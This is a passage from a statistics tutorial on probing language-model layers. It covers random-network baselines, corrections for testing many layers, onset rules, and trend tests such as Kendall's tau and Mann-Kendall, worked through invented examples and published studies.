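| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

As the models grow, the lead over random weights rises from 12.2 to 18.6 points, but the normalised gain falls because fine-tuning improves even faster. The fall does not by itself show that larger models learn less about semantic roles in pre-training. A paper that reports the ratio should also report the three scores behind it. The ratio is also unstable when fine-tuning barely beats the random network, because the denominator is close to zero.

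In both the pre-trained and the random condition, Griffiths and Musolesi froze the layers but trained the word embeddings along with the probe, because the input used a separator token in a role that was new to the models. The numerator, 12 to 19 points, therefore includes whatever the embeddings learned from the task.

In a stricter test, they froze all embeddings except that of the separator. The lead over random weights shrank to −0.5, 0.5, 2.7 and 3.6 points from the smallest model to the largest, and was significant only for the two largest. Nearly all of the change came from the pre-trained networks, since the random ones did not get worse. Most of the original gain seems to have come from adapting the embeddings to layers that could use them. Griffiths and Musolesi point out that the smallest models may have had too little capacity to pass task information through a single trainable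 token.

Putting the stricter scores into the formula, with the same fine-tuned scores, gives normalised gains of about −0.02, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10. Freezing one more set of weights therefore changes the size of the gains and makes them rise with model size instead of falling.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is meant to have a readable meaning. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies, then scored each feature by how accurately a language model could predict which tokens activate it from a written description of the feature. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models.

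Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. As with probes on averaged embeddings, a feature that detects a single word is easy to describe and doesn't require the network to be trained.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. With some of its weights frozen at random values, the autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 when fully trained. It scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, when probes used only a few features, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, when the researchers edited features to change the model's output. This tests the autoencoder, as a control task tests a probe, whereas randomising the network tests what the network's training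 contributed.

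## Testing many layers at once

A researcher who tests one uninformative layer at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing every layer raises that risk. If $m$ layers are independent and none of them contains the property, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level. At the 5% level, this is 46% for 12 layers and 81% for 32. Statisticians call it the family-wise error rate.

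### Why the best layer scores too high

Reporting only the best layer inflates its score for the same reason. On 200 balanced items, random guessing has a mean accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so if the probes on 32 layers all guessed independently, the best would average about 57%. With 12 layers, the best would average about 56%.

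The scores of real layers are correlated. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and researchers usually train and test all the probes on the same items. Probes on neighbouring layers therefore tend to make mistakes on the same items. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of $r$, the best layer's average lead over chance would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r = 0.9$, the best of 32 noise layers would average 52.3%. The bias disappears only if all layers give the same score.

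The maximum score across layers is also inflated when the layers do contain the property. In the invented example, layers 9, 10 and 11 score 69%, 71% and 70%. If the true accuracy of all three were 70%, the highest of their scores would average about 72.7% with independent errors, and somewhat less with correlated ones.

The position of the peak can be even less reliable than its height. Kazei probed for whether a model answered obscure questions correctly, and the layers that scored within one standard deviation of the peak spanned nearly the whole network. Kazei therefore draws no conclusion about depth from that peak.

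### Choosing the layer on separate data

A researcher can remove the bias from the reported score by choosing the layer on one set of data and scoring it on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, chooses the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, and only then uses its evaluation sets.

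Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much choosing the best layer by its test accuracy inflates the reported score. They trained probes to recover facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, from 12 layers in each of 16 language models. They divided the words into three folds and, for each test fold, used the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. The ordinary best-layer accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.9 points higher, depending on the task. The bias was probably small because each task had about 800 examples and the layers were correlated.

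Acharya and colleagues' choice of layer depended partly on the test data. They chose the layer for fold A by accuracy on folds B and C, but the probes tested on B had been trained partly on A. Removing this influence requires a second cross-validation inside the training folds, which they did not run.

The best layer may change even when the score is stable. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chose probe directions on one held-out split and scored them on another. The AUROC at the paper's fixed layer stayed within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept. For sentiment in a LLaMA model, a difference of 0.002 in AUROC moved the best layer from 14 to 16.

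Fixing one layer for the main analysis helps only if the researcher fixes it before seeing the results. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests whether language models can locate changes that researchers make to their activations. The researchers chose the setting for the main comparison after examining a sweep of layers and strengths. At that setting, a probe located the change 83.1% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model's own answers. When the researchers instead selected the setting for the model's answers, those answers reached 89.6%. The gap therefore depends heavily on the chosen setting.

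### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

Scoring a chosen layer on data that weren't used to choose it gives an unbiased score for that layer. To make claims about several layers, a researcher has to correct the p-values for the number of tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twelve layers, each p-value must be at most $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$. On 200 balanced items, this requires at least 120 correct answers, compared with 113 for a single test. In the invented example, layer 4 no longer passes with 116 correct answers, but layers 5 to 12 still do. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% no matter how the layers' results depend on each other.

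Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $\alpha/(m-k+1)$, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, then declares that test and all those with smaller p-values significant. The table shows the results of all three methods for the five weakest layers of the invented example. The other seven layers are significant under all three.

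| Layer | Correct of 200 | p-value | Rank | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 122 | 0.0011 | 8 | 0.0042 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 |
| 4 | 116 | 0.014 | 9 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 112 | 0.052 | 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.09 | 11 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 |
| 1 | 108 | 0.14 | 12 | 0.0042 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Layer 4 narrowly fails Holm's method but passes Benjamini–Hochberg. Its threshold under Benjamini–Hochberg is as high as 0.0375 because eight other layers have small p-values. This dependence on other layers makes the method risky for deciding where a property first appears. In *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, Rousselet (2024) simulated 15 groups with no effect alongside five with an effect. As the real effects grew, the chance of a false positive among the other 15 rose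 to well above 5%. Rousselet calls this weak control, because the method guarantees the family-wise error rate only when there are no effects anywhere. Bonferroni and Holm provide strong control, which holds whether or not there are effects in the other tests.

A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows for any dependence between tests. It divides the limits by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 3.1 for twelve layers. The limit for layer 4 then drops to 0.012, and the layer fails again.

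*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) tests, layer by layer, whether content words and function words differ in how their position affects four language models. It reports a depth as significant only if the difference passes the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and has the same direction in all four models.

Researchers can also avoid correcting across layers by testing a single summary statistic specified in advance. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, takes this approach. Such a test can't show which layers are responsible for the result.

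### The maximum-statistic permutation test

Bonferroni allows for the worst case, so it is unnecessarily strict when layers are strongly correlated. The maximum-statistic permutation test accounts for the correlation in the data when setting its threshold. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* credits the approach to Westfall and Young.

1. Shuffle the labels once and use this same shuffle for every layer.
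2. Train and score a probe on each layer, and record only the highest score.
3. Repeat this $B$ times to get $B$ maxima.
4. Compare each layer's real score with the maxima.

The p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, as in an ordinary permutation test, but $b$ now counts the maxima that are at least as high as the layer's real score. This p-value is already corrected for the number of layers.

The threshold can be set from the highest score across layers in each shuffle because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, at least one test is a false positive exactly when the highest score passes the threshold. A threshold that only 5% of these maxima exceed therefore limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. Every layer needs the same shuffle, because shuffling each layer separately would make the null scores less correlated than the real ones and the maxima too high.

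In the invented example, the required score depends on how correlated the layers' results are. If the twelve layers were independent, a layer would need 120 correct answers, as with Bonferroni. If they all gave identical answers, 113 would be enough. Layer 4, with 116 correct answers, could therefore pass or fail. According to *PERMUTOOLS*, the maximum-statistic correction misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni or Holm.

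Using the same shuffles for every layer also reduces the number of shuffles needed. Jalal-Kamali ran 200 shuffles for each layer, which could not give a p-value below about 0.005. The Bonferroni limit for the 20 layers tested is 0.0025, so no layer could have passed it. With shared shuffles, a layer whose real score exceeds the highest score across layers in each of the 200 shuffles has a p-value of about 0.005, which already accounts for testing all 20 layers.

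The scores must be comparable across layers. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) emphasise this condition for brain images in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. If shuffled scores vary much more at one layer than at the others, that layer supplies most of the maxima and makes the test too strict for the rest. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* solves the same problem for time points in brain recordings by subtracting each time point's average null score and dividing by the standard deviation before taking the maximum. A researcher can standardise layers the same way.

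Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied the test to 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention modules of Mistral-7B. For each head, Robbani measured the distances between the activations for different demographic groups and correlated them with differences in the groups' real survey answers. The study covered six kinds of groups, such as combinations of age and party, and used 2,000 shuffles of the group labels.

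When the labels were shuffled, the highest correlation among the 1,024 heads averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the kind of group, and its 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.46. Chance alone therefore often produces a best head with a correlation close to 0.4, which might look impressive if only that head were reported. With the real labels, the highest correlation exceeded the 95th percentile for all six kinds of groups.

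The maxima passed this test but were not accurate estimates. When Robbani chose heads on part of the data and scored them on the rest, the correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 for age and party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for race and religion. The choice of head was also unstable for race and religion. No head ranked first in more than 22 of 200 random splits, whereas one head ranked first in 87 for religion and party.

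### Onset rules with a fixed cut-off

The onset layer is the first layer at which a property counts as decodable under a stated rule, such as a fixed accuracy threshold. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed the 16 layers of a small language model for moral content and defined the onset as the first layer with at least 60% accuracy, or 10 points above chance.

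A fixed cut-off is easy to apply and to compare between papers, but its strictness depends on the size of the test set. On 200 items, a 60% cut-off requires 120 correct, the same as the Bonferroni requirement for twelve layers. One of Reblitz-Richardson's datasets has 40 test pairs, or 80 sentences. On 80 independent sentences, a guesser would reach 60% about 5% of the time at a single layer, and about 53% of the time at one or more of 16 independent layers. On 10,000 items, a guesser would almost never reach 60%, but a layer whose accuracy was reliably 58% would also miss the cut-off.

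The cut-off also doesn't account for how well the words alone predict the label. A classifier that used only word counts reached 63% on the same dataset, so a layer could pass without encoding anything beyond the vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson separately requires the probe on this dataset to beat the word-count classifier by at least 10 points.

### The first significant layer

A null-calibrated rule replaces the fixed accuracy threshold with one computed from shuffled labels. Rousselet tested several such rules on simulated brain recordings with 251 time points and a known onset at 160 milliseconds. The table shows each method's median error and how often it put the onset too early across 10,000 simulations.

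| Method | Median error (ms) | Too early (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22 late | 32.3 |
| Maximum statistic | 44 late | 1.5 |
| Cluster sum | 34 late | 0.3 |
| Change point | 24 late | 5.6 |

The cluster-sum method adds up the test statistics of neighbouring significant points and compares each sum with the largest sums from shuffled data. The change-point method looks for points where the curve's mean and variance shift. Benjamini–Hochberg had the smallest median error in estimating onsets, but it placed almost a third of them before the effect began. Networks have far fewer layers than these recordings have time points, so the exact figures don't carry over to probing.

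Rousselet also objects to the logic of all rules based on the first significant point. An onset requires an effect to be absent and then present, but a non-significant result does not establish absence. In the invented example, layer 5 passes Bonferroni and layer 4 does not, yet layer 5 is right on only six more sentences. If only layer 5 were right on 23 sentences and only layer 4 on 17, the paired test would give a p-value of about 0.21, which is weak evidence that anything changes between the two layers.

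### Requiring several layers in a row

Another remedy is to require several consecutive significant layers, so that a single layer that is significant by chance doesn't count. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Clifford and McNally (2020), in *Analyzing Event-Related Transients*, studied this rule for recordings of brain activity in animals. In their simulations, the noise was correlated over about five measurements. Requiring three significant measurements in a row reduced false positives but left them above the nominal rate, while requiring five brought them to that rate or below. The required run has to be about as long as the span over which the noise is correlated.

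Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested whether the same problem affects layers. They first built artificial data from 200 imaginary proteins, with representations at 65 successive stages. About 12% of each protein's building blocks, called residues, belonged to a pocket, a site where another molecule can bind. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues added a pocket signal from a known stage on, along with noise that followed

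$$\epsilon_\ell = \rho\,\epsilon_{\ell-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta_\ell$$

where $\eta_\ell$ is fresh noise and $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring stages. They then looked for the first run of three or five stages above a threshold from shuffled labels. The brackets give 95% intervals from resampling the proteins.

| Signal | True onset | $\rho = 0$, three in a row | $\rho = 0.9$, three in a row | $\rho = 0.9$, five in a row |
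|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, late | 20 | 20 [14–20] | 20 [0–21] | 20 [20–21] |
| Strong, early | 5 | 5 [5–5] | 5 [0–5] | 5 [1–5] |
| Weak | 20 | 22 [0–23] | 1 [0–22] | 20 [0–22] |
| None | – | none | none | none |

With correlated noise, the three-stage rule put the weak onset at stage 1, 19 stages too early. The weak signal's scores stayed close to the threshold throughout, and a chance rise that lifted one stage above it tended to lift the next ones too. Requiring five stages recovered the correct onset, but the exact match may be partly luck, because the interval still ran from 0 to 22 and the table gives one recovered onset per case, not an average over many simulated datasets. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend treating an onset with such a wide interval as unresolved.

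They then probed Boltz-1, a network that predicts how proteins and other molecules fold together. They trained probes on the output of each of its 48 blocks to predict which residues belong to a pocket, using 1,820 proteins, 534 of them for testing. For the null distribution, they shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times and used each shuffle at every layer, which gave 100 null trajectories that preserved the correlation between layers. The threshold at each layer was the 96th smallest of its 100 null scores.

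To measure the false-positive rate, they tested each null trajectory against thresholds from the other 99. The ranges below cover four groups of proteins.

| Layers required in a row | Null trajectories with an onset (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71 |
| 2 | 22–32 |
| 3 | 12–17 |
| 4 | 5–9 |
| 5 | 4–7 |
| 6 | 3–5 |
| 7 | 2–4 |

If the 48 layers were independent, a run of three would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. The real rate of 12 to 17% is more than 20 times as high because neighbouring layers are strongly correlated. The five-layer rule came close to the nominal 5%. With only 100 trajectories, a rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so these data barely distinguish four layers from five. A network with a different depth or correlation between layers may need a different run length, which researchers can find by repeating this check on their own null trajectories.

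### Accumulation depth

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested whether pocket information appears in later layers for unfamiliar proteins. They divided the proteins into four groups by whether the protein family and the pocket each resembled structures available before the network's training cutoff. But all 48 layers exceeded their thresholds in every group, so the onset was always the first layer and could not distinguish the groups.

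They had planned a substitute for this case, the accumulation depth. It is the first layer that reaches 90% of the total gain over the first layer's score:

$$\ell_{90} = \min\left\{\ell : M_\ell \ge M_0 + 0.9\left(\max_k M_k - M_0\right)\right\}$$

Here $M_\ell$ is the probe's score at layer $\ell$, and $M_0$ is its score at the first layer measured. In the invented example, accuracy rises from 54% to 71%, so the 90% mark is 69.3%. Layer 10 is the first to reach it, but one more correct sentence at layer 9 would have made layer 9 the accumulation depth. The measure depends on the observed peak, so noise in that peak affects it. Rousselet criticises similar measures for brain recordings because they need a reliable peak and, by design, give an onset later than the true one.

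Familiar families with new pockets had the greatest accumulation depth on all three sets of features, at 22, 27 and 26. On the first set, the depth was 14 for new families with familiar pockets, 15 when both were familiar, and 17 when both were new. The order of these three groups varied between sets.

Familiar families with new pockets were also the hardest to decode. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues compared every pair of groups on each set of features, using one common layer per set, and applied Holm's method to the resulting 18 tests. The smallest possible p-value with 2,000 resamples was 0.0005, which Holm's method multiplied by 18 to get 0.009. After this correction, only the nine comparisons involving familiar families with new pockets were significant. The p-value for one of the others rose from 0.0255 to 0.23.

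### Weak signals appear to start later

Two properties can differ in onset only because one has a stronger signal. Suppose probe accuracy for two properties starts to rise from 50% after layer 4, by 4 points per layer for one and 2 for the other. Under a 60% cut-off, the stronger one has its onset at layer 7 and the weaker one at layer 9. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues warn that this effect could have produced the result they expected, because the unfamiliar proteins were also likely to have the weaker signal.

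They therefore planned to simulate pairs of curves with the same onset and the same noise but different strengths. They would interpret a delay in real data as a difference in timing only if it exceeded the delay in these pairs. They did not subtract the simulated delay from the real one because the simulated delay depends on arbitrary settings, such as how steeply the signal rises.

Accumulation depth avoids the problem when two curves have the same shape. If both properties in the example level off at layer 14, both reach 90% of their gain at layer 13. With real data, the accumulation depth of a weak signal is less certain because noise is larger relative to the gain. The group with familiar families and new pockets had the weakest signal and the latest accumulation, and the study gives no confidence intervals for the depths. This group accumulated later in all three sets of features, but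 these come from the same proteins and network.

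## Kendall's tau as a summary of a trend across layers

Onset and accumulation depth each identify a single layer, but a claim that a property becomes easier to decode with depth concerns the whole curve of probe scores. Researchers often summarise this curve with a rank correlation between layer number and probe score, such as Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the score rises at every layer, −1 if it falls at every layer, and near 0 if, across pairs of layers, the deeper layer scores higher about as often as it scores lower.

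### Counting pairs of layers

A pair of layers is concordant if the deeper layer has the higher score and discordant if it has the lower one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ layers, the simplest version of the coefficient is

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator of tau is the total number of pairs. In the invented example, the scores from layer 1 to layer 12 are 54, 56, 55, 58, 61, 63, 62, 66, 69, 71, 70 and 68, and the 12 layers form 66 pairs. Six pairs are discordant: layer 2 scores higher than layer 3, layer 6 higher than layer 7, layer 10 higher than layer 11, and layers 9, 10 and 11 all higher than layer 12. The other 60 are concordant, so tau is (60 − 6)/66, or 0.82.

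Without ties, tau is twice the share of concordant pairs, minus 1, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out in a study of language-model benchmarks. A tau of 0.82 therefore means that the deeper layer scores higher in 91% of pairs of layers, and a tau of 0.6 means that it does in 80%.

Tied scores are common with small test sets, where only a limited number of accuracies are possible. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. It adds nothing to the numerator of tau-a but still counts in the denominator, which pulls tau-a towards zero. Tau-b adjusts the denominator:

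$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_x)(N-T_y)}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of pairs tied on each variable. Layer numbers are never tied, so $T_x = 0$. If a paper rounds the invented scores to the nearest 5%, they become 55, 55, 55, 60, 60, 65, 60, 65, 70, 70, 70 and 70. This leaves 52 concordant pairs, 1 discordant pair and 13 ties. Tau-a is 51/66, or 0.77, and tau-b is 0.86. Tau-b can't reach 1 when only one of the two variables has ties, and its maximum with these ties is 0.90.

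If every layer has the same score, as in the untrained copy that gets 62% throughout, tau-a is 0 but tau-b is undefined (0/0). Researchers should report which version they use, since some software returns tau-b by default.

### The Mann-Kendall test

The difference $C-D$, usually written $S$, is also the statistic of the Mann-Kendall test, which Henry Mann introduced in 1945 to detect trends over time. To test for a trend across layers, a researcher uses layer number in place of time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend* explains that the test requires neither a linear trend nor normally distributed residuals.

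The null hypothesis is that the scores are independent draws from one distribution, which makes every order of the layers equally likely. Without ties, $S$ then has an average of zero and a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \frac{n(n-1)(2n+5)}{18}$$

For twelve layers, the variance is 212.7, so the standard deviation is 14.6. The usual continuity correction moves $S$ one unit towards zero, from 54 to 53, which gives $z = 53/14.6 \approx 3.6$ and a two-sided p-value of about 0.0003.

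With so few layers, the p-value is easy to calculate exactly. Of the 479,001,600 possible orders of twelve scores, 10,569 have six or fewer discordant pairs. The exact two-sided p-value is twice that share, or about 0.00004. The normal approximation gives a p-value about six times too large here, because it is inaccurate far from the centre of the distribution.

Exact calculation also gives the limits of the test for shallow networks or for studies that probe only a few layers.

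| Layers | Two-sided p-value of a perfect order | Lowest tau significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.083 | none |
| 5 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.00005 | 0.64 |
| 12 | below 0.00000001 | 0.45 |

With four layers, even a perfect rise isn't significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test, because two of the 24 possible orders are as extreme, which gives a p-value of 0.083. With five layers, a perfect rise has a p-value of 0.017, but a single discordant pair raises it to 0.083.

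### Spearman's rho

Published layer studies often use Spearman's rho instead of tau. Spearman's rho compares each layer's rank by depth with its rank by score. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of layer $i$, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the invented example, the squared differences add up to 18, so rho is 0.94, compared with a tau of 0.82. Rho is usually further from zero than tau, and for weak correlations in normally distributed data it is about 1.5 times as large. A rho of 0.6 in one study therefore does not necessarily mean a stronger trend than a tau of 0.45 in another.

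Because rho squares the differences, one layer far out of place affects it more than several layers slightly out of place. Suppose the scores of twelve layers rise from each layer to the next, except that each odd-numbered layer has swapped scores with the one after it. This makes six discordant pairs, so tau is 0.82 and rho is 0.96. If the scores instead rise in order except that the seventh-lowest is at layer 1, there are still six discordant pairs and tau is unchanged, but rho drops to 0.85.

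The difference matters for the embedding layer, which often behaves unlike the layers above it. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) measured how well the representations in each layer of a language model could be decoded from readers' brain activity. With a decoder that used the sequence of words, the decoding score was 9.7 percentage points at the embedding layer, peaked at 16.8 at layer 2, and fell to 10.4 at layer 32. Rho was −0.98 over layers 1 to 32, but −0.81 when the embedding layer was included.

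One layer out of 33 caused the whole change. If the scores fell at every step from layer 1 to layer 32, but the embedding layer had the lowest score of all, rho would be −0.82 and tau would be −0.88. A paper should state whether its trend includes the embedding layer, whichever coefficient it uses.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports values of Kendall's tau between 0.51 and 0.84 for five similarity measures at layer 5 of an image network. These values come from a test that reduces the rank of one layer's representations, so they don't measure whether a score rises from layer to layer.

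### Different curves with the same tau

Tau uses only the order of the scores, so it does not measure the size of a rise. If accuracy rises in equal steps from 50.5% to 53% across twelve layers, tau is 1, which is higher than the 0.82 in the invented example, where accuracy rises from 54% to 71%. A rise of 2.5 points could be real on a large test set, but it would rarely be of much interest.

Sen's slope is a natural measure of the trend's size to report with tau. *Non-Parametric Trend Analysis*, n-clinton's tutorial on trends in satellite images, defines it as the median slope over all pairs of observations. In the invented example, the 66 slopes have a median of 1.73 points per layer. The perfect but shallow rise has a Sen's slope of only 0.23.

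Tau can also miss a strong pattern. In the series 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, the score rises steadily to layer 7 and then falls steadily, but tau is only 0.09 because there are 36 concordant and 30 discordant pairs. Many linguistic properties are easiest to decode in the middle layers, so a low tau doesn't mean that depth is irrelevant to them.

Splitting the curve at its peak would give a tau of 1 before the peak and −1 after it. But a researcher who chooses the split after seeing the scores will find some rise and fall even in noise. A comparison fixed in advance is better, such as the average score of the middle third of the layers minus the average of the rest. In the series above, layers 5 to 8 average 10.5 and the others average 4.5.

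A U-shaped curve can also produce a moderate tau. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed for sentiment in four diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually refining a noisy or masked version of it. The accuracies below are from two models with the same twelve-layer architecture.

| Layer | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM (%) | 80.9 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
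| SEDD (%) | 81.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 81.8 |

Over these seven layers, tau is 0.90 for MDLM and 0.52 for SEDD. *Steering Without Breaking* describes accuracy as increasing with depth in all four models, but SEDD's accuracy is only 0.3 points higher at layer 9 than at layer 0. Its positive tau comes mostly from the recovery after an early drop of at least 3.7 points. The paper suggests that SEDD's training first disrupts the separability of the embeddings and then rebuilds it, a pattern that tau alone does not show.

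Small reversals in the middle barely affect tau. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports a measure of the separation between candidate classes in models for tabular data. The measure rose from 0.055 at layer 0 to 0.125 at layer 9, fell to 0.104 at layer 13, then rose to 0.147 at layer 20 and 0.247 at layer 23. Only one of the ten pairs among these five values is discordant, so tau is 0.8. A plot of the scores at every layer would show the dip.

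Whether a curve trends upward can depend on the distance between the layers compared. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, construct a series that rises by one unit at almost every step but has rare, very large drops. Nearly every short stretch rises, although the series falls overall. They therefore define a local version of the Mann-Kendall statistic, which compares only observations within a chosen distance of each other.

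### Why the standard p-value is too small

The main error in testing a trend across layers is treating the layers as independent observations. The twelve scores in the invented example come from one network and the same 200 sentences, so if layer 5 scores high by chance, layer 6 probably does too, and the effect fades only gradually over the next layers. The curve therefore has long drifts, which can create many concordant pairs even if no layer is truly better than another.

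False trends arise because nearby layers are more strongly correlated than distant ones. If every pair of layers were equally correlated, every order of the layers would still be equally likely, and the Mann-Kendall p-value would be correct.

Romano and Tirlea prove that the Mann-Kendall test can have the wrong false-positive rate for dependent data however long the series is. In a long series without a trend, the variance of $S$ exceeds the textbook value by a factor of

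$$1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation between the ranks of scores $k$ layers apart. If this correlation is 0.5 for neighbours and halves with each further layer, the factor is 3, and a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 26% of the time. If it starts at 0.8 and shrinks by a fifth with each layer, the factor is 9 and the false-positive rate is about 51%. With only 12 layers the factors would be smaller, but still well above 1.

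A permutation test that shuffles the order of the layers doesn't account for the correlation between neighbouring layers, because shuffling destroys that correlation and reproduces the textbook null distribution. Romano and Tirlea show that the two distributions are identical when there are no ties.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) makes this error. It probes the layers of a language model for hallucination in separate parts of a citation and correlates each probe's AUC with layer number.

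| Part of the citation | Spearman's rho | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DOI | 0.763 | 0.0000004 |
| Authors | 0.600 | 0.0003 |
| Title | 0.554 | 0.001 |
| Venue | 0.371 | 0.037 |

These p-values match the standard formula for 32 independent layers. If correlation between layers doubled the variance of rho, the p-value for venues would rise to about 0.14. The trend for DOIs would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.003. The error from treating the layers as independent is therefore most serious for weak trends.

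The same problem affects correlations between two curves. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests whether the layers where a linear probe works well are also the layers where adding a vector to the activations changes the model's output. Over layers from several families of concepts or models, rho between the two was 0.777. None of 10,000 shuffles of the steering effects within families gave a rho that high. But any two smooth curves that rise with depth will correlate, and the paper acknowledges that its shuffles do not preserve the correlation between layers.

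It relies instead on a partial correlation of 0.507 that controls for layer number, with a p-value below one in a billion. The control removes a shared straight-line trend, but the p-value still treats all 130 combinations of layer and family as independent. Shifting one curve along the layers by a random amount, as He and colleagues did with their measures over training, would preserve the smoothness of both curves.

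Smoothing the scores before calculating tau makes the problem worse. Replacing the invented scores with averages over three neighbouring layers leaves only one discordant pair out of 45 and raises tau from 0.82 to 0.96, without adding any information. In *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020) measured this effect in simulated time series by calculating the trend in the variance within a moving window. A tau at the 90th percentile with a window of 5% of the series was only at the 60th percentile with a window of 50%.

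### The Hamed and Rao correction

Hamed and Rao (1998), in *A modified Mann-Kendall trend test for autocorrelated data*, proposed a correction that keeps tau unchanged and increases its variance when neighbouring observations are positively correlated. The corrected variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}^*(S) = \operatorname{Var}(S)\left(1 + 2\sum_{i=1}^{n-3} \frac{\binom{n-i}{3}}{\binom{n}{3}}\, r_i\right)$$

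The factor in brackets is the ratio of the actual number of observations to an effective sample size. To estimate the correlations $r_i$, the researcher calculates Sen's slope, subtracts the line with that slope from the scores, ranks what is left, and calculates the correlation between ranks $i$ layers apart. In the software version described in R Documentation's *mmkh*, the correction uses only the significant correlations.

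In the invented example, correlations of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on would give a factor of about 2.2. The z-score would fall from 3.6 to about 2.5, and the p-value would rise from 0.0003 to about 0.013.

The correction works well for long series. When Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated series of 12,000 observations, the corrected distribution was much closer to the true one. With shorter series, the estimated correlations are less reliable. Butler (2015), in *Mann-Kendall for autocorrelated data*, generated 100 observations without any trend, each correlated at 0.8 with the next. The ordinary test gave a tau of −0.27 and a p-value of 0.00007. The correction used an estimated factor of 3.5 and raised the p-value to 0.033, still significant at the 5% level. With the true correlations, the factor would have been nearly 8 and the p-value about 0.15.

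Twelve layers are far too few for this method. Each estimated correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29, and subtracting a fitted line removes some of the slow drift that the correction is supposed to measure. In the invented example, the only significant correlation is −0.59, between scores two layers apart. That value gives a factor of 0.35, so the correction raises the z-score from 3.6 to 6.1, although nothing about the network justifies the extra confidence.

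Romano and Tirlea instead divide the statistic by an estimate of its standard deviation before shuffling the order. Their test remains exact for independent observations and becomes valid for a wide class of dependent ones as the series grows. Its validity is not guaranteed for dependent scores from 12 or even 80 layers.

### Null distributions from labels and untrained networks

A researcher can generate null curves that already contain the correlation between layers, rather than estimating that correlation. As in the maximum-statistic test, the researcher uses the same shuffle of the labels at every layer, so each shuffle gives a whole curve and one tau. The researcher then compares the real tau with these null taus using the usual permutation formula.

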